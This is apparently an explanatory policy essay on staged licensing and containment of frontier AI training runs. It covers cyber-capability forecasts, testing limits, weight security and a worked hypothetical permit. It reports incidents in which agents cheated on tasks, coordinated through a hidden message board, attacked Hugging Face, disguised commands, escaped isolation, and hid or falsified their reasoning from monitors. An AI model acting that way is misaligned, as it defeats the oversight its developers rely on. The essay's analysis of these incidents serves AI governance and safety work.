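The most striking recent surprise came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built as a long-lasting test. It has strong security and, unlike the institute's earlier networks, no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

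*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, in 15.4 hours and for $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

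The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often such an attack would succeed against an alert security team, but it is still good evidence of a large difference between the models.

Irregular, a security testing firm, used tests with a wider range of difficulty, which help show whether the skill itself jumped or only the score. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on simulated attack scenarios rose from 27 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent with GPT-6 Astra. In a second set of tests, against real software and hardware, success on the hard challenges rose from 17 to 39 percent, and neither model solved any in the top category. These results are roughly what the ten-step arithmetic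 predicts. The underlying skill improved a great deal, and the all-or-nothing test registered that improvement as a change from never succeeding to always succeeding.

A score of zero also looks the same whether a model fails at the first step or the last. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that that model had "clear limitations against hardened targets". Anyone deciding on that evidence whether to approve the training of the later GPT-6 Astra could reasonably have expected the limitations to shrink, but would have had little reason to expect success in every run.

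OpenAI also gave some warning, but only once it had a model to test. Its safety framework rates a model "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level.

Leaving hacking out of the training tasks probably won't prevent a model from learning to hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that this ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. A useful forecast therefore has to cover abilities the developer isn't trying to produce.

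### Tests during training

*Certified Safe* would require tests of a run's checkpoints, which reduce how far a forecast has to extrapolate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of training to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times as much computation. A regulator with results from halfway through a run would need to extrapolate only by a factor of two. If a checkpoint did much better than expected, the developer could also pause before the weights became more capable and therefore more dangerous to lose.

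An early checkpoint can mislead people, though. Epoch found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Some of the skeptics had seen results only from the early version. A regulator that tested only the early version would have cleared a considerably weaker model than the one that went into use.

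Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks that people first used for this comparison. Epoch could see the difference clearly only after other researchers released harder tests. A developer planning tests for a long training run should therefore include some that its current model fails almost completely.

A finished model can gain abilities even when nobody changes its weights. AISI plots progress in The Last Ones against the number of tokens a model may use, and gave some models up to 100 million per attempt. If testers stop much earlier to save money, they may miss what a patient attacker could achieve. Better software tools can also increase what a model can do, and further training can bring out skills that it rarely shows by default. Testers can allow for this by giving the model a large token budget, good tools and some extra training on the dangerous task.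 But they can't give it tools that don't exist yet, so a test result becomes less reliable over time.

Models that recognize a test and behave better during it weaken the evidence further. In the earlier field-trial example, a clean result from a method that catches a harm 90 percent of the time cut the chance of that harm from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Suppose the harm is a dangerous tendency in a model, and a model with that tendency has an even chance of recognizing the tests and behaving well throughout. The tests then reveal the tendency only 45 percent of the time, and after a clean result the chance that the model has it is still almost 6 percent. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the others.

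Testers sometimes search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. Such a remark is good evidence that the model noticed the test, but a model can presumably act on a suspicion without writing it down, so the absence of a remark is weaker evidence that it didn't notice.

### The rule of three

Even if a model behaves the same in tests as in use, passing every test doesn't rule out rare failures. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence.

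The rule follows from asking how high the failure rate *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Suppose a developer asks a model 3,000 times for help with something dangerous, and it refuses every time. At 95 percent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If people make a million such requests, the model could fail 1,000 times. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million requests, the developer would need three million trials without a failure. Automated tests can run that many short questions, but hardly that many attacks that take 15 hours each.

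Long tasks are usually tested only a few times. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones in ten attempts. The approximation is rough for so few trials, but by the exact formula, a model with a true success rate of 26 percent would still fail all ten about one time in 20. A 26 percent success rate would be plenty for an attacker, who can keep trying. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all twelve of its attempts, which is more informative because it puts the model's success rate above about 78 percent under the conditions of the test. Even thousands of runs may therefore be too few to show that a model is safe, although a dozen can be enough to show that it is dangerous.

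The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three thousand polite requests in English reveal little about how the model answers a determined user who splits a request into innocent-looking parts. For a harm that nobody thought to test, *n* is zero however many other tests the developer runs. Someone would still have to watch for such harms after release, as the general surveillance of engineered crops is meant to do.

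## 2023 to 2026: containing models during training and internal use

When a developer can't forecast a model's abilities or fully test for them, it has to contain the model while it finds out more. Biologists contain organisms in a sealed room, but the equivalent for a model is less obvious because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. During reinforcement learning, the model also runs programs on the company's network, often as thousands of copies acting as agents, which use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one.

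The equivalent of a sealed laboratory for a model would need three boundaries. Weight security keeps thieves from copying the model's weights. Isolation, often called sandboxing, keeps the model's actions inside its test environment. Access control limits which staff and company systems may use the model. Any of these can fail while the others hold. Thieves can copy the weights of a well-behaved model, and a model can attack another company's computers even if its own weights are secure.

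Biosafety levels are an obvious template, and *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* (stepanlos, 2023) tried to apply them to AI. In this scheme, the counterpart of infectivity might be a model's ability to copy itself. The post, by a self-described non-expert, points out that people who work with germs have a personal reason to be careful, since they are likely to catch the disease first. AI developers are in less immediate danger from their own work, so guidelines that are only advisory for biologists may need legal force for AI companies.

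### Keeping the weights from thieves

In 2024 researchers at RAND defined five security levels (SL) for model weights, according to the strongest attacker a company could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals who look for easy targets and put moderate effort into each.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a dishonest employee.
- **SL4:** routine operations by the most capable hacking organizations, which mostly means state intelligence agencies.
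- **SL5:** the operations to which those same organizations give top priority.

In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached SL3, and that companies might need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach the top levels.

Companies' current security is harder to establish, because they describe it themselves and can't publish much detail without helping thieves. Anthropic gave one of the fuller accounts in May 2025, when it tightened security for its model Claude Opus 4. It listed more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. But the standard it set itself excluded attacks by the most capable state attackers and some sophisticated insiders. On that description, Anthropic was probably near SL3 and well short of SL5.

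Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. This works because the weights are so much larger than the text a model normally sends out:

**copying time = size of the weights ÷ outgoing data rate**

A trillion-weight model that takes up two terabytes contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A thief could copy it in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, copying would take almost 19 days, which would give the company time to notice. The limit can't be zero if the same computers answer customers, and it doesn't prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

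A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Stronger security for the weights doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to look for customers who are collecting answers on a large scale.

RAND's levels describe human attackers, but a model that is good at hacking is a new kind of insider, because it already runs inside the network of the company that trains it. GPT-6 Astra took over the UK institute's hardened test network in every run it completed.

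### Gates the companies set themselves

In 2023 the UK government described an approach called "responsible capability scaling". Under this approach, a company names in advance the abilities that would make a model too risky, commits to particular protections for each, and is ready to pause if the protections aren't in place. Most leading developers adopted some version of this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists conditions for halting development among the elements that the developers' policies share.

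Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were no more useful to an attacker than a search engine. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Each level called for security for model weights and safeguards on use, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models advanced faster than its protections.

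Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't shown that the model did. This rightly placed the burden of proof on showing that the protections were unnecessary.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave the frontier to less careful ones. It still assesses its models and publishes reports on their risks. Its argument may be correct, but a threshold no longer restricts a company if the company can cross it without the protections and explain itself in a report. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organizers of a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the change.

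Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and automated AI research, and recommends how securely to protect model weights at each level, with reference to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a relevant level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the framework extends that review to large-scale internal use.

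Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, but kept the older one as the foundation (OpenAI 2026).

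For a Critical model, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards for that level. Fortune (2026) points out that this commitment is voluntary, although European law requires frontier developers to have such a policy. OpenAI therefore measures the model, writes the standard and decides whether it has met that standard.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

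In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models, including one it never planned to release. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents behaved.

Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another through an internal service that their separate environments shared. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

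The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

This was a failure of isolation, and the number of agents made it much more likely. Suppose each agent has a small chance *p* of finding a gap and the agents search independently. With *n* agents:

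**chance that at least one finds the gap = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in the isolation, the chance that at least one of ten agents finds it is about 1 percent. With 1,200 agents the chance is 70 percent, and with 20,000 it is practically certain that one will. One discovery can be enough, because an agent that finds a way to communicate can share it with the others. A developer that tests its isolation with a handful of agents therefore learns little about how it will hold up in a large run.

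Hugging Face's security alarms detected the intrusion, and its staff later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from their logs. OpenAI had received an earlier warning when the shared service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and it began handling this as a security incident the next day, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The main message board appeared on that service three days later, so OpenAI evidently hadn't closed the route.

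METR's account is unusually good evidence because its investigators read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. But three people spent only six days at OpenAI, and they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the material, though they called these agents often unreliable. Their data also lacked some of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note.

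In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had also disguised some of the commands they ran. All the cases METR saw were small, but a company that relies on such records to decide whether a model is ready for the next stage can't assume they are accurate.

METR has since asked for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, with deep access to the company's material. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, a long time for a developer that releases several models a year.

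### Two pauses

OpenAI's Critical gate faced its first serious test in August 2026, when preliminary results for Astra were too strong to rule out that the model had reached that level. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but it did not stop all work on the model. The gate had an effect, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's response met its promise to halt.

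Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced wider changes. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence about its models' behavior from smaller-scale training and tests. Many other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments.

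OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every test and training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it watches, which is a lot but still practical for a system that could prevent a repeat of what happened in July.

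On September 20 an agent in a training run found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they took about five times as long as they should have.

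This time OpenAI's own monitoring found the failure, and the agent did little harm. But the episode shows that OpenAI was much better at detecting an escape than at stopping one.

OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until October 1 after a model escaped containment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company added two independent layers of protection to block the escape route. It never resumed training that model and planned a new run with improvements to the model's behavior. TechSpot also notes that Anthropic has admitted that its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations.

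American politicians responded with proposals for "kill switches". A bill introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Stan reports that some experts have doubts, because large models run in data centers around the world and the developer may not control them all. This objection is much weaker for a training run, which normally takes place on computers the developer owns or rents.

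### Research, staff use and release

During the second pause, OpenAI began to turn its scattered rules into something closer to a staged system. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case, but calls that standard "aspirational" because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behavior.

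In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. In the table, "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and "classifiers" are programs that detect dangerous requests or actions.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
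|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff tools, with access to the internet, company messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Products for people and organizations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterward |

During research, OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. Three layers of isolation separate the models from the outside world, and the company monitors everything they produce. 日本時事新聞 lists OpenAI's reasons for being strictest at this stage. The models may not have finished their safety training, and nobody watches most of their actions individually. Research projects can also be larger than anything a customer would run. For example, OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem.

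OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack these barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. It is much better for OpenAI to find such gaps than for Hugging Face to find them. The test is still limited, because today's strongest model may miss a gap that its successor will find. Containment therefore depends partly on forecasting what the next model can do, even though it is supposed to protect people when forecasts fail.

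The company also built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the control system itself breaks down. It works even if researchers haven't built a switch into their own programs. That should prevent a repeat of September's failure, provided someone decides to intervene.

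If 10,000 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in the 35 seconds before the stop took effect. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. But in September the alert took 12 minutes and the stop took hours, so faster detection and faster decisions would probably matter more.

The gate between research and staff use is the hardest to judge. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model, OpenAI removes most of the isolation and relies more on alignment. By then the model has passed tests of its behavior and of how easily people can monitor it, including some that replay real coding work by OpenAI's staff. Whether that is enough depends on how well the tests predict the model's behavior when it can reach the company's source code for the first time.

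In an earlier case, before OpenAI put an internal model back into use, it replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. OpenAI reports that the monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and that staff judged everything it missed to be low severity. This is a sensible test before redeployment, but it mainly shows that the new safeguards work on problems OpenAI already knew about.

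No one outside OpenAI has to agree before staff start using the model. The internal advisory group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them. OpenAI says outside testing of its most capable models happens before public release, but employees may have used the model for a good while by then.

### Models that stay inside the company

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what their developers intend. METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently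 ruling out misalignment".

That kind of safety is fragile, because the next model will be more capable. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Anthropic showed the outside reviewers examples that it left out of the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could not have found this weakness from the public version alone.

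A month later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at the two companies that were far more powerful than the public ones. The sources said these models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

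Anonymous sources are hard to assess, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, these sources are closer to the models than any regulator is, and their account is consistent with what OpenAI has published about its own incidents. If models can disguise their reasoning, that also weakens the monitoring that every stage of OpenAI's system depends on.

Staff at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. This would reduce misuse by outsiders, but the most capable models would then stay in internal deployment permanently instead of passing through it on the way to release. Current American and European laws don't require approval for internal deployment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

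*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the government testers at AISI, also warns that risks now appear earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. The institute wants to develop better practices with the companies but does not seek to impose requirements.

Anthropic's spokesperson also said the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security. A training permit would similarly require a developer to hold back a run until its protections improved, but in this case Anthropic set the condition itself and decided when it had met it.

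## A staged permit worked through for one training run

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, in a country where it needs permission from a licensing office. The permit in this example is hypothetical, and no government has proposed it. It combines parts of the rules for engineered organisms, the licensing proposals and the developers' own practices, and uses round numbers to make the consequences easy to work out.

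The developer plans 6 × 10^26 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning. The pre-training is enough to train a model with two trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. If each of the developer's 100,000 chips sustains 10^15 useful operations a second, the whole run takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

### The application

The office has 30 days to decide on the application. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA takes up to 30 days to review a plan for a drug trial. The developer forecasts the model's test scores at each checkpoint, gives a range for each score and explains the evidence for the forecast. It also lists the risks it will test for and describes the barriers around the run. Those barriers need what *Certified Safe* calls a "safety buffer", meaning they would hold a model somewhat more capable than forecast.

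The application also includes a written dissent, an idea from OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for its own training runs. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, somebody from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the argument, and any of them can veto the run. The permit keeps these rules because they are good, but all the reviewers work for a company that wants the model, so the office also has to agree to the run.

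### Four stages

| Stage | What containment means | Evidence needed to leave | Who decides | Time limit | What sends the model back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed training | No internet; agents cut off from one another; weights on certified computers with a cap on outgoing data | Scores within the forecast ranges, or an accepted explanation; results for every named risk; barriers that withstood attack by the developer's strongest models | The office, once the developer's own reviewers agree | 14 days to decide; permission lapses after 12 months | A score above its range or a gap in the barriers stops the run until the office accepts a new plan |
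| Restricted internal use | 200 named employees; the model works on copies of code and cannot change its own training, monitoring or permissions | 30 days of complete records; an explanation of every serious alert; tests of the safeguards against misuse | The office, with one outside examiner | 14 days to decide; lapses after 6 months | The model bypasses a control or gives a false account of what it did |
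| Limited outside trial | 50 vetted organizations, with access only through the developer's servers | 45 days of records; misuse below an agreed rate; outside testers who cannot reliably defeat the safeguards | The office, with two outside examiners | 21 days to decide; lapses after 6 months | A serious incident, or a way around the safeguards that the developer cannot fix within 48 hours |
| General release | Any customer, but the weights stay on the developer's servers and monitoring continues | To remain on sale, a risk report every six months | The office | Renewal every 12 months | Serious harm, or a change to the model or its tools that raises a named risk |

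If nothing goes wrong and the office uses all the time it is allowed, the model reaches general release 124 days after training ends. The office could often finish sooner, because it can read results as they arrive.

The law also has to settle what happens if the office misses a deadline. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal system in which government testers would have to evaluate a model before its release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the testers could not block the model, and that the developer could release it anyway if the testers ran out of time. The safeguard would therefore depend on having enough testers. Under the permit here, a missed deadline keeps the model at its current stage, as with field trials in Europe, but the developer can ask a court to order a decision within a week. This should help provide the prompt decisions and right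 of appeal that American courts may require of a licensing law.

The office's own judgment also needs limits. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, recounts that the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 followed another company's report of a way around the model's guardrails rather than a systematic evaluation. Under the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) proposed that same month, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. This would protect developers from political grudges, but it would leave the evaluator alone to judge the danger. As a compromise, the permit requires the office to tie each refusal to a published test but lets it decide whether the developer carried out the test properly.

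The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, takes another approach. As Sexton explains, a private auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. That power would be useful in an emergency, but the bill would not require anyone to approve a model before its public release.

Permission for internal use lapses after six months, so a company can't keep using its strongest model privately without producing new evidence. "General release" here means selling access. Publishing the weights needs a separate decision because, like releasing a gene-drive mosquito, it can't be undone.

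### Provisions for surprises

Each named risk is written as a hypothesis that a test could support or undermine, such as "Given 15 hours and ordinary tools, this model can take over a hardened company network in more than one attempt in ten." A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would fail 12 attempts in a row 28 percent of the time, but 30 in a row only 4 percent of the time. The office therefore asks for 30 attempts, which copies of the model can make in parallel.

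Anthropic's framework covers four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up any of the others. Khan notes that loss of control and AI-driven improvement of AI have no accepted measure. For those two, the developer has to show that each barrier works even if the model tries to get past it, and can't use a clean test result as a reason to remove one.

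Testing only named hypotheses would miss any ability that nobody thought of. The permit therefore requires the developer to submit all its earlier results, as European organism law does, and sets aside computation equal to 2 percent of the run for an open search. That is 2 × 10^25 operations, about the estimated total for training GPT-4. Testers, half of them from outside the company, give the model unfamiliar tasks and tools and read the transcripts for abilities that nobody predicted. Since nobody knows how likely such a search is to find a hidden ability, the office should be only modestly reassured if it finds none.

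The full tests take place at seven checkpoints. Three come during pre-training, at 1.5, 3 and 6 × 10^26 operations, and the other four follow at intervals of 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning, or about every 12 days. Between checkpoints the developer runs lighter tests daily, a layered approach that *Certified Safe* also recommends. Checkpoints based on compute alone could miss a run that learns unusually fast. OpenAI has suggested that developers share a set of thresholds judged partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The permit could require an extra checkpoint if perplexity falls unexpectedly. That would help mostly in pre-training, since reinforcement learning can add skills without making a model better at predicting text.

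Some events stop the run automatically. OpenAI's systems already halt a job if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and the company's guidelines call for an automatic pause if nobody answers a priority alert in time. Under the permit, the run also stops if a score exceeds its forecast range or someone discovers a flaw in the barriers. A flaw in a barrier stops every run that relies on it. During a hold, the developer stops changing the weights and shuts down the training agents, but can still test isolated copies.

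The developer must report every hold to the office within 24 hours. Anthropic's framework and California's law both allow 15 days for serious incidents, but this run would get through 13 percent of its computation in that time. Tying the duty to holds also avoids a problem of definition, because it is much easier to establish whether a run has stopped than whether an incident is reportable. Khan points out that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

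Finally, the office can order tests that matter only for the next stage, which European authorities can't do for organisms. A model in sealed training has no access to staff email, so how it would behave with email doesn't affect whether training is safe. But employees may connect it to their email a month later, so the office can order a trial with a simulated mailbox while the model is still sealed. The total cost of such tests can't exceed 1 percent of the cost of the run, which limits how many the office can order.

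### An unexpected hacking ability

On day 93, after 8 × 10^26 operations, the developer saves a checkpoint and sets 30 copies of it to attack the test network. The forecast was a success rate of at most 10 percent. By the next day nine copies have succeeded, and the run stops automatically. If the true rate were 10 percent, nine or more successes would occur in about one in 500 tests, so the result is almost certainly not luck.

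The developer reports the hold to the office on day 95. It urgently needs to check whether the sealed environment is still secure, because it designed that environment for a weaker model. Staff disconnect the remaining network links and search the agents' records since the last full checkpoint for escape attempts. OpenAI's guidelines require records that nobody can alter afterward, and such records are most useful in a search like this. The staff find no attempts, which is reassuring, though a skilled agent might not leave an obvious trace.

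The open-search testers then study the nine successful attacks. In six of them, the model used a previously unknown flaw in the virtual-machine software on the test network. The developer uses the same software to isolate its training agents. So the test has revealed a gap in the barrier as well as a new ability, and the hold extends to the developer's two other runs. The developer also reports the flaw to the software's maker, since other companies rely on the software.

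Next, the developer tests the checkpoint from 7 × 10^26 operations, which succeeds once in 30 attempts. If the attack had ten equally hard steps, the two results would correspond to about 71 and 89 percent accuracy per step. The skill has grown quickly but did not appear all at once, and it will probably keep growing. At 95 percent accuracy per step, the model would succeed in 60 percent of its attacks.

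On day 108 the office decides whether training can resume. *Certified Safe* suggests asking whether the board would have authorized the run if it had known the revised forecast. The office concludes that the board would have, but only with stronger barriers. The developer must fix the flaw, add a second layer of isolation that uses different software, and then let the new checkpoint attack both layers for five days. Training can then resume, with full tests every 5 × 10^25 operations, or about every six days. When employees get the model, it will have no connection to the company's live network. The outside trial will start with organizations that defend critical infrastructure, a group that Sexton would also put first.

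The office could instead end the run. This would prevent a stronger model, but the weights from day 93 would still exist, so a refusal has to include an order to delete them or lock them away.

OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that 14 days may be too short for a firm conclusion. OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026 that the model might have reached its Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had on September 1, 25 days later, after further tests. The office therefore treats the model as having the ability until the developer shows otherwise, so it can set conditions without waiting for certainty.

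*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares gates of this kind to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Westover mainly criticizes a system that blocks only dangerous deployments, but the comparison also fits this case because the model may have had its new ability for nearly 12 days before anybody measured it. It helps to shorten the intervals between checkpoints and to build the barriers for the most capable model that could plausibly exist at the next checkpoint, rather than for the one the developer last tested.

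### The cost of a delay

At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, idle chips cost:

**100,000 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $4.8 million a day**

The 14-day hold would cost about $67 million if every chip stood idle, or 12 percent of the run's $556 million cost at the same price. But a developer usually has other work, and if 70 percent of the chips did something equally valuable, the loss would be $1.44 million a day, or about $20 million in all. That work would have to come from outside the stopped runs, such as serving customers or running small experiments like those OpenAI ran during its August pause.

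False alarms would add to the cost. With ten tests at each of seven checkpoints, and a 2 percent chance that any test wrongly exceeds its range, the developer should expect 1.4 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is about 76 percent. With all chips idle, false alarms would cost about $13 million on average if a repeat test cleared each one within two days, and about $94 million if each took two weeks to clear. The office should therefore repeat any test that exceeds its range before trying anything slower.

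Delayed sales could cost the developer more than idle chips. If the model would bring in an extra $5 billion a year, each day of delay postpones nearly $14 million of revenue. The developer would still earn most of that money later, unless a competitor releases a similar model first.

### A lighter route for familiar runs

The full procedure would be wasteful for a run much like one that the office has already reviewed. As von Kries and Winter note, European law allows easier procedures for organisms that authorities know well, and *Certified Safe* suggests that small changes to an existing model might not need a review board. A run counts as familiar if it meets four conditions:

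- The design, training methods and types of data closely match those of an earlier model that went through the full procedure and has been on general release for at least six months.
- The planned compute is at most twice that model's, with a similar share of reinforcement learning.
- The top of the forecast range for every named risk is no higher than the earlier model's actual score.
- The developer's forecasts for the earlier model were within their ranges at nine out of ten tests or better.

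The developer then gives 14 days' notice, and the office confirms that the run qualifies and publishes its name. Training needs two checkpoints instead of seven, and internal use and the outside trial can take place at the same time. If any score is above its range, the run moves to the full procedure.

The run of 10^27 operations might qualify if its predecessor used 5 × 10^26. It would not qualify if reinforcement learning had grown from 10 percent of the predecessor's compute to 40 percent of the new run's, because the forecast would then be based on a different kind of training.

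Here too, a familiar model isn't necessarily safe. If its predecessor was an excellent hacker, it needs all of its predecessor's safeguards. Familiar runs can also drift far from the original model, since after five in a row, each twice the size of the last, the newest would be 32 times the original size. The comparison must therefore always be with the last model that went through the full procedure.

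### Where models differ from organisms

While a model's weights stay on the developer's servers, the model is easier to recall than a crop, because the developer can cut off every customer at once and a seed company can't. Once somebody has copied the weights, the developer can no longer recall the model. A thief can copy them in minutes, whereas seeds take a season to multiply. The permit therefore requires strong weight security from the first day of training, even though nobody has yet shown that the model is dangerous. The early stages of a permit for an ordinary crop can be more relaxed.

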